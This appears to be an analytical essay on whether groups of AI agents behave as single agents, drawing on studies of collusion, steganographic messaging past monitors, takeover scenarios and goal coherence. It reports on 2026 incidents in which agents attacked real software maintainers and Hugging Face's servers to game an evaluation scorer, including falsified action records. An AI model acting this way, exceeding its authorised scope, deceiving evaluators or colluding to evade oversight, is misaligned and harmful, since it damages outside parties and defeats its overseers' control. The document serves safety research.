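| Instance 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Instance 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each instance is consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q", so the group holds three judgements that can't all be true. This problem is called the discursive dilemma. The instances won't install the update if they vote directly on the conclusion, but they will if they vote on P and Q separately and let the results settle the matter. Predicting what the group will do therefore requires knowing how it votes as well as what every member thinks.

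A group can do something that all its members oppose. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that this is worth doing only if the danger is serious, the guard works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker doubts a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the purchase. But two of the three accept each claim, so if the group votes on each claim separately and acts on the results, it will buy the guard. A group of AI agents could similarly take a dangerous step that each agent would have rejected alone, and testing the agents one at a time would miss this.

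List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered procedures that work for any combination of members' views, provided each member's views are consistent, and that give every member equal weight and treat every proposition in the same way. No such procedure can guarantee that the group will have a view on every question, avoid contradicting itself and accept whatever follows from its views.

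A group can avoid the theorem's result by giving up one of its conditions. It can put one member in charge, or vote on the premises and let those votes fix the conclusion. It can also require a larger majority and leave some questions undecided. In the software example, requiring more than two-thirds support would prevent contradictions. Fewer than a third of the members would then disagree with the group on any one proposition, so at least one member would agree with it on all three, and that member's views are consistent. With only three members, however, this rule requires unanimity.

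The problem also disappears if an odd number of members can line up so that, for every proposition, everyone who accepts it stands to one side of everyone who rejects it. The majority's views will then be exactly those of the member in the middle.

AI collectives are well placed to use these solutions, because an orchestrator can have the final say and copies of one model will often hold similar views. The discursive dilemma therefore gives little reason to expect well-organised groups of AI agents to be incoherent, but it is a reason to study how a group reaches decisions as well as what each member would decide. Agents from many companies that interact only through a market have no agreed procedure for making decisions, so nothing keeps their combined behaviour consistent.

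### Formal tests of agency

List's conditions leave a lot to the observer's judgement. Researchers have proposed more exact tests, but designed them mainly for single systems.

#### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two descriptions of the same system. One treats it as a device, which reacts to its situation by a rule, such as turning whenever it meets a wall. The other treats it as an agent, which chooses moves that lead to a goal, with occasional mistakes. An observer starts by giving the two descriptions equal odds, works out how probable each makes the system's actual moves, and updates the odds by Bayes' rule.

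One test compared the agent and device descriptions of a triangle moving round a grid, with four coloured balloons as its possible goals. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description made its path more than 900 times as probable as the device description did. When it ran in circles, the device description fitted its path much better. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because it would have been hard to get there by accident. An agent can therefore be quite inefficient, and it can also change goals, as long as the observer allows for an occasional switch.

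The method requires a clearly identified system with inputs and outputs. For a group, someone must first decide which instances belong to it, and this is often the point in dispute. An observer who treats the actions of a thousand instances as one combined output is comparing one large agent with one large device. It is more useful to compare one agent with a thousand agents that have separate tasks. An observer could in principle add the description of a thousand agents, but the calculation would be enormous. If each instance has four possible moves, the group has 4^1,000 possible combinations of moves.

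#### Changing the effects of an action

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. They object that a test based only on what a system does might mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happened to fit a pipe and block the water as well as a valve. The rock would do nothing new if the pipe were wider, but a firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them.

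The main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, but the floor is icy, and one time in four the mouse slides the opposite way. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time. If experimenters make the ice worse, so that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four, and give the mouse time to learn this, it will start trying to go left if it is an agent. The experimenters can then arrange for the mouse's position to have no effect on whether it gets cheese. If the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

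A thermostat fails this test. If the heater began to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. The thermostat and its designers together would pass, because the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which stop adapting once training ends. Agents built on language models are less clear-cut, because they can read that circumstances have changed and revise their plans without any change to their weights.

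This is the easiest of the formal tests to apply to a group. It assigns decisions to the same agent if they respond to the same valued outcome, wherever they are made. Suppose a hundred instances are collecting passwords for a company's network, and experimenters tell them that the passwords have stopped working. If they all look for another way in, their decisions depend on a common outcome, and they count as one agent. If each keeps collecting passwords because that is its task, they count as a hundred agents.

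The test can also group agents that others would separate. It might count workers striking for the same pay deal as one agent, though List denies that they are one. To run the test, experimenters must be able to change the consequences of the instances' actions and let the instances learn of the change. That is possible in a simulation, but much harder with agents already at work across the internet.

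#### Degrees of goal-directedness

Agency may be a matter of degree. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure it by how much better we can predict a system's behaviour if we suppose that it pursues a goal than if we guess at random.

Take a mouse that can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction based on the cheese gives an 80 per cent chance to the side where the cheese is. To score the prediction, we take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, and average over many trials:

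- Supposing that the mouse wants cheese: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50
- Guessing at random: ln 0.5 = −0.69
- Goal-directedness: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success.

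The score depends on how hard the goal is, because success at an easy task is weak evidence that a system was trying. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that counted as the goal in a simulated world with a cliff, the best policy's score fell.

The definition covers any set of decisions, so researchers could in principle apply it to a whole group. But a high score wouldn't show that the group is one agent. A thousand of these mice in separate boxes, each with its own cheese, would together score about 193 out of a possible 693 for the goal of maximizing the total cheese eaten, even though they have never met. To test whether the mice act as one agent, an experimenter would have to make that goal conflict with each mouse's goal of eating its own cheese, for instance by letting one mouse give up its cheese so that two others could eat. The equivalent test for AI would be to see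 whether instances neglect their own tasks when this helps the group, without being instructed to.

The measure can also be hard to apply, because researchers need to be able to run different policies in the system's environment, and the computation may be too large for realistic cases. They can miss a goal by measuring the wrong outcomes, so a low score doesn't prove that a system or a group has no goal.

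### Why copies of one model do not average out

Copies can move together without being one agent. Suppose 1,200 copies of a model each have a one-half chance of joining some harmful plan. That is about as many agents as METR found communicating before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the copies decide independently, their differences will largely cancel out and close to half of them will join. The standard deviation, which measures how far the share typically strays from one half, is

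√( p(1 − p) ÷ n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] )

Here p is each copy's chance of joining, n is the number of copies, and ρ is the correlation between any two copies' choices. The correlation is 0 if the copies choose independently and 1 if they always make the same choice.

| Number of copies | Standard deviation if independent (percentage points) | Standard deviation if correlation is 0.1 (percentage points) |
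|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 21.8 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 16.5 |
| 1,200 | 1.4 | 15.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 15.8 |

Suppose each of 1,200 copies of an AI has an even chance of joining a plan. If the copies decide independently, the share that joins will nearly always be between 47 and 53 per cent. If their decisions have a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation is about 16 percentage points, so 35 per cent might join on one occasion and 65 per cent on another. If the plan needs two-thirds of the copies, enough correlated copies will join about one time in seven, assuming that the shares roughly follow a bell curve, while enough independent copies will practically never join.

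Adding more copies hardly helps when their behaviour is correlated. As a group, a million copies with a correlation of 0.1 are as unpredictable as ten independent ones. A company that expects the sensible majority of its agents to outweigh the few that misbehave may therefore have far less protection than it would if the agents were independent.

A modest shared influence can produce such a correlation. Suppose the copies share a system prompt that changes from day to day. On half the days its wording gives every copy a 66 per cent chance of joining, and on the other days a 34 per cent chance. Each copy still makes its own choice, but over many days the correlation between any two is about 0.1. A news story they all read, or a flaw left by their common training, could have the same effect. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents' choices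 can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication.

Correlated behaviour alone doesn't make many instances one agent. People on a street all open their umbrellas when it rains, but they aren't acting as a group. Correlated instances can still be as dangerous as coordinated ones for a short time. Correlation can also help defenders, because a flaw they find in one copy is probably present in the rest.

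Similar agents might also cooperate because each expects the others to reason as it does. Hammond and colleagues discuss this reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two instances must each decide whether to report the other for breaking a rule. With invented payoffs, each gets 3 if both stay silent and 1 if both report. If only one reports, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Reporting gives an instance a higher payoff whatever the other does. But an instance may reason that a near-copy of itself will probably make the same choice. If the chance of this is m, the average payoff is 3m for silence and 5 − 4m for reporting, so silence is better when m is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

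If two instances each have even odds of staying silent and their choices have a correlation of 0.1, they make the same choice only 55 per cent of the time. This correlation is strong enough to spoil the averaging but too weak to make the two instances protect each other in this way, though very close copies might be correlated enough. Some decision theorists reject the reasoning because one instance's choice doesn't cause the other's. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI systems would reason like this.

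### Karnofsky's population argument

The writer Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI could overpower humanity through numbers alone. Arguments for this risk often assume a system far more intelligent than any person, but he imagined an AI that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer, and no more.

Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky used estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to calculate that the computing power used to train the AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run on less hardware, and their number might reach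 billions.

He compared this to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. We would worry about them even though they had no bodies here. The copies could also wait before fighting. In most revolutions, people avoid hopeless attacks and wait until they see a chance to win together. AI systems could likewise do useful work for years, becoming more numerous and more deeply involved in the economy, before moving against people.

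One objection is that rival companies and governments would all have AI, so none could dominate. Karnofsky replied that this balance of power wouldn't help if the AIs on every side preferred to cooperate with each other, because the AIs people relied on for defence would then be working against them.

He applies the discrete-agent model to a whole population and assumes the coordination that is in dispute. He asked readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he left the reasons for later essays. The essay makes a good case that a coordinated population would be extremely dangerous, but it isn't evidence that copies would coordinate.

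The copies might be dangerous even if only some of them coordinated. By Karnofsky's figures, they would outnumber the active and reserve members of the US armed forces by more than a hundred to one, so even 1% of them would be a larger force. But the other 99% would still be working for people, who could use them to find the rebels. The danger then depends on whether the loyal copies would report what they saw.

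### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify what can go wrong between AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Their categories are also useful for identifying when a population of agents would fail to act as one.

Agents miscoordinate when they have the same goal but can't fit their actions together. Hammond and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules that they describe as requiring drivers to pull over to the left. Both versions had the goal of letting the ambulance through, and either rule would have worked if both had followed it. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

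Copies of one model are less likely to miscoordinate because they start with the same habits. More capable agents can also discuss what to do. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI improves, except where agents must act in a split second or can't communicate. Miscoordination is therefore a weak long-term defence against the kind of population that Karnofsky describes.

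Conflict is more likely to last. It arises when agents have different goals and fail to reach an outcome that would be better for all of them. In GovSim, a set of resource-sharing simulations, language models fished the same lake, grazed animals on the same pasture or managed pollution. Even the best model kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of runs. When one agent in such a situation takes too much, the others often take more as well, and the resource soon runs out.

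Those models were from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at sharing. But however capable they are, two instances with identical weights will still bargain against each other if one works for a buyer and the other for a seller. Loyalty to different customers could keep a population of copies divided if it is stronger than any goals the copies share.

Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, and it can unite agents that are meant to compete or to check each other's work. After German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017, profit margins rose by 28 per cent in places with two competing stations. Hammond and colleagues report this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high, although they were much simpler than today's AI agents.

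Language models can also conceal their cooperation. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, one model had to hide a message in ordinary text for another to read while an equally capable model monitored them. GPT-4 succeeded 26 per cent of the time without training for the task. Success rates rose considerably when the two models shared background knowledge that the monitor lacked. Copies of one model share much of their background knowledge, but a third copy monitoring them would share it too.

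Collusion can produce several factions rather than one united population. Sellers that fix prices together, for example, are still opposed to buyers. Collusion is most worrying when it includes the agents that people rely on to report trouble, because the loyal majority in Karnofsky's scenario would then be no protection.

A group may also acquire a goal that none of its members started with. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation programs on a social network that gradually shift users' political opinions, although each program only removes unwanted posts or tries to keep people reading. They compare this to termites, which build a mound that no single termite could plan. In early 2025, they knew of no case in which advanced AI agents had formed such a collective agent. They thought forming one might be easier for AI agents than for insects, since AI agents can copy themselves and share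 what they learn.

These divisions are weakest when one developer runs all the copies for a single purpose, which is how Karnofsky's scenario begins. The copies then have the same habits and instructions, and no rival customers to serve. If the developer sold access to them, they would do different tasks for different customers. The population would then be less like an army, unless the copies also kept a goal of their own that they put ahead of that work.

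## How coherent AI systems are in experiments

Copies of a model can share a goal only if each copy has one. The coherence theorems do not prove that capable systems must have consistent goals, so researchers have tested whether models choose and act consistently. The results seem to conflict. In one study, larger models' preferences fitted a single ranking better, but in another, models made more erratic mistakes the longer they worked.

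### Preferences that fit one ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and the models could answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options because a model with no preference often picks the same letter regardless of which outcome that letter represents.

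They then estimated the utility that each model gave to every outcome. To allow for inconsistent answers, they gave each utility a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that a model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a kayak has a mean utility of 1, ten dollars has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The value in brackets is 1, so the model should pick the kayak 84 per cent of the time.

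Utilities like these can't represent preferences that run in a circle, as the traveller's do between Memphis, New York and Chicago. A system that answered by tossing a coin would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, while the largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results, and to valuing some situations for what they would probably lead to.

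The rankings from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also changed little when the researchers translated the questions, relabelled the options or placed long software engineering records before the questions. This is good evidence that the answers were more than a random collection of opinions from the training data.

The results from Mazeika and colleagues are weaker evidence about behaviour. They also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's choices also implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference when asked directly.

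Larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, which resembles Bostrom's prediction that agents will try to keep their final goals. Mazeika and colleagues note that this does not show models actively resisting such changes. The preferences were also fairly easy to change. When the researchers trained a small Llama model on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

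### Bias and variance in mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead of preferences. They asked whether very capable AI would fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They generally ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

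Bias is the distance between the model's average behaviour and the correct behaviour. Variance measures how much separate attempts scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose three agents repeatedly try to repair a program, and ten automated tests check each repair. A pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, so a perfect agent would score 1 on every test.

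| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: always passes nine tests and always fails the tenth | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |
| Erratic: passes each test nine times in ten | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| Weak: passes each test half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |

Suppose two agents fail tests equally often, but one always fails the same test while the other's failures vary from run to run. If the first agent always fails a test that looks for a security hole, it behaves as if it wants to leave the hole open, although it may just not know how to close it. Running the second agent again will usually fix the problem.

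Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 models. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. On all the tasks, mistakes became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Models also reason for longer when a question is hard, so difficulty might explain the pattern. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment, which groups questions by reasoning length, can't support Hägele and colleagues' conclusion. They had also compared different attempts at the same question. Longer-than-usual attempts were considerably more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Differences between questions can't explain this, but longer reasoning may not be the cause either, since an attempt that goes wrong early could end up both longer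 and less coherent.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes than smaller ones at every level of difficulty. Their remaining mistakes were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest questions, though this trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps. The researchers conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

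### What counts as incoherent

The weak agent in the table fails five times as often as the erratic one, but its error-incoherence is lower. For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so it rises whenever an agent gets better at the test. This effect can't explain why longer attempts were more incoherent, because they were no more accurate, but it does make comparisons between weak and strong models harder to interpret.

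RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper moves between this technical meaning of "incoherence" and the ordinary one. The distinction matters for judging danger. Suppose an AI inserts a carefully planned back door in one of every ten programs it writes. Since the correct number of back doors is zero, 90 per cent of its error is variance. The AI would score as highly incoherent, even though each back door is the work of a competent adversary.

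A commenter on RobertM's post asked how models could be getting less coherent while the length of the tasks they can complete keeps growing. Both can happen because error-incoherence describes the kind of mistakes that remain, not how many there are. *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment* reports an earlier suggestion by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's co-authors, that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. In an invented example, a system with a capability of 10 that applies half of it coherently has an effective capability of 5, while a less coherent system with a capability of 100 that applies a fifth of it has an effective capability of 20.

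Developers can also reduce variance by averaging several answers to the same question. When Hägele and colleagues did this with o4-mini on science questions, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, and bias stayed the same. Averaging is harder for an agent that acts in the world, because it can't repeat an action such as sending an email and average the results. It could still compare many draft plans before acting.

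The study's most important limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that its tasks had clear right answers and they saw no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what developers wanted. They worry that where such a mismatch exists, bias would dominate as models become more capable. Arguments for the discrete-agent model are mainly about that situation, so the study does little to refute them.

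### Why both studies can be right

Mazeika and colleagues mostly measured one-letter answers to questions about hypothetical outcomes. Hägele and colleagues measured attempts at tasks, some of which took many steps, so an early mistake could affect later ones. An AI system might have consistent preferences but pursue them erratically, just as a person might rank careers in the same order every year but make erratic progress towards any of them.

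Mazeika and colleagues pooled repeated answers before fitting the utilities, which removes much of the inconsistency that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. A model could therefore have a very orderly average ranking and still behave unpredictably on any one occasion.

A discrete agent of the kind Omohundro and Carlsmith describe would need settled preferences to give it an aim, and consistent behaviour to achieve that aim. Larger models had more settled preferences, but the evidence on whether they behaved more consistently was mixed. Neither study tested whether a model's utilities predict what it does during a long task, and both used models that are now well behind the best.

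### Whether agents keep the goals they are given

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested persistence more directly. They put models in charge of a simulated hedge fund and told them to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pressed them to reduce emissions instead. Drift measures how far the fund's investments depart from the assigned goal:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in line with the goal − money against it) ÷ total budget

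Drift ranges from 0, when all the money serves the goal, to 1, when all of it works against the goal. A fund with $80 in profitable stocks and $20 in low-emission ones has a drift of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.2.

Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, but every newer model showed no drift or almost none. The newer models then took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but struggled to pursue it effectively. Across the experiments, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift. A similar test in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

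In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. The takeover results suggest this was because these models tend to continue whatever pattern they find in their context, which is a simpler explanation than that they were defending their original goal. If so, two instances with the same weights and instructions might pursue different goals because they have different histories. That strengthens the doubt about whether an AI that copied only its weights would also copy its goals.

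The software around a model also affects how long the model keeps working. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to work until they had produced a set number of distinct, valid items. In some settings, agents with standard control software never finished a task, while software that kept a list of the remaining work raised the success rate to between 25 and 50 per cent. On tasks that involved finding items, software that tracked progress reached 69 to 78 per cent and eliminated duplicates.

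An agent can drift from its goal without acquiring a new one. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In binding drift, the goal is still in the agent's context, but the agent loses track of what the goal refers to. An agent told to protect a customer database might start protecting the wrong database. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from later contexts, so the same agent might stop protecting anything. In both cases, the agent would behave quite differently from the chess robot, which guards its goal against change.

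### The July attack, replayed

A security incident provides the clearest evidence of a gap between a model's judgement and its conduct. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

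In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The model had described the maintainer as a "persona", as if the person were part of the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistaken belief caused the attack. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their full history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed its misleading language, and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about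 the situation.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it still continued the attack, either preparing it or carrying it out, in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

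Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. In 90 per cent of its answers on this point, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12 per cent, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation. The researchers listed 15 types of invalid argument, and every one favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on. If the errors had been random, some should have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to finish the task.

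The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
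| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 might attack if the obstacles were smaller. The low rates for newer Claude models are also hard to interpret, because those models suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret for a different reason, because in 89 per cent of runs it said the results of its actions were fabricated.

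### Which goals to attribute to a model

Someone might conclude from Mythos 5's answers alone that it wants to avoid harming people, but from its actions alone that it wants the flag. By Dennett's test, the desire for the flag better describes the model during the exercise because it predicts the attack. The desire to avoid harm predicts what the model says when a researcher stops to question it.

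Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may carry over to direct questions better than to long, difficult tasks. Alternatively, a question may draw the model's attention to harm that it otherwise ignores. Explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs, depending on the model. When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn during the task, it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence for this hadn't become stronger.

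It would therefore be a mistake to infer from an interview that Mythos 5's weights have one set of goals. It is safer to attribute goals to an instance in a particular situation, and to test them there. This counts against the simplest discrete-agent picture, in which a model has the same goals wherever it runs. But a single run can still be dangerous, because an instance determined to finish its task can carry out a harmful plan over many steps.

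In the replays, sixteen pieces of information about the maintainer did not stop the attack, but a direct instruction stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. A system pursuing its own goal against its operators would have had less reason to obey, which suggests that Mythos 5 was behaving more like an agent that will do almost anything to complete an assignment unless someone forbids it. The replays covered only the exercise, so they can't show whether Mythos 5 would have pursued anything further once it had the flag.

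## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face under both models

The replays of Mythos 5's attack followed one instance at a time. In the same month, about 1,200 instances in an OpenAI evaluation found a way to communicate with each other, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI called this the first known unauthorised attack by a collective of AI agents.

Most public information about the agents' behaviour comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote the first with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

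### From a request for help to an attack

The evaluation, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use that flaw to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw did not allow a break-in.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that other agents were using the same internal store of software packages. It left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by the end of 13 July the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

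Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, which would have earned a perfect score if submitted. But some agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Most of what the agents did over the next few days, including the attack, was an attempt to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not have.

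About ten hours after the message board began, an agent arrived with the same impossible task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. It called itself PHASEONE, with a suffix that OpenAI redacted. The founder sent it a file of notes, and PHASEONE began organising hundreds of agents to find a general way of deceiving the scorer. While it was active, it sent about 10 per cent of the assignments on the board. Agents often passed on parts of the work they received, and nine of the 30 agents investigators sampled had received work that could be traced to PHASEONE.

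The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this research, though PHASEONE was not its main coordinator. Agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent called 38148C found working login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it found a way to read private data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join. That afternoon an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on the servers. It became one of the coordinators, who assigned other agents to separate "lanes" of the attack.

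OpenAI found that its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including JAN183411, stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended these runs, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only a week later, after an alert about suspicious activity on its own systems.

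### How much the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. Instances of GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and may have made them look more honest and better coordinated than they were. This is a serious weakness here because the discrete-agent and diffuse-system models differ partly on how well the agents coordinated.

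About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had withdrawn the research model even from its own researchers, and the investigators could not run it. So they could not replay the attack and change one fact at a time, as researchers did with Mythos 5. Nearly all their evidence came from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI did not ask them to investigate how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

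### Goals, resources and persistence

The intentional stance explains the attack well. If we suppose that an agent wanted to pass its test and believed that the scorer would check its methods, we can understand why it attacked a company that had nothing to do with setting the test. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent.

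| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtain credentials or infrastructure that agents could share | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program in their own task | 25 |
| Help other agents or the group | 21 |

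The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. If they are roughly right, two-thirds of the agents sought resources that would be useful for many purposes, much as instrumental convergence predicts. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them. JAN183411 reasoned that even records of failed attempts might contain something new, and that it had a large budget for looking.

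Some agents also changed their plans when an action stopped being useful, which is the behaviour Kenton and colleagues test for. PHASEONE hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the program it had to break into, and sent agents to check. They found no connection, and PHASEONE seems to have then lost interest in the attack. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

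OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and it found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. But persistence alone does not explain why they joined. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly fifty times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Instances with the same weights behaved very differently depending on whether they had an honest way to succeed.

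Their aims also seem to have been narrow. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". When Hugging Face revoked the agents' credentials, some noted the loss and waited. Investigators found falsified records of an agent's actions in at least 96 transcripts. These falsifications were small tests, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer. The agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people, although the investigators could have missed subtler deception.

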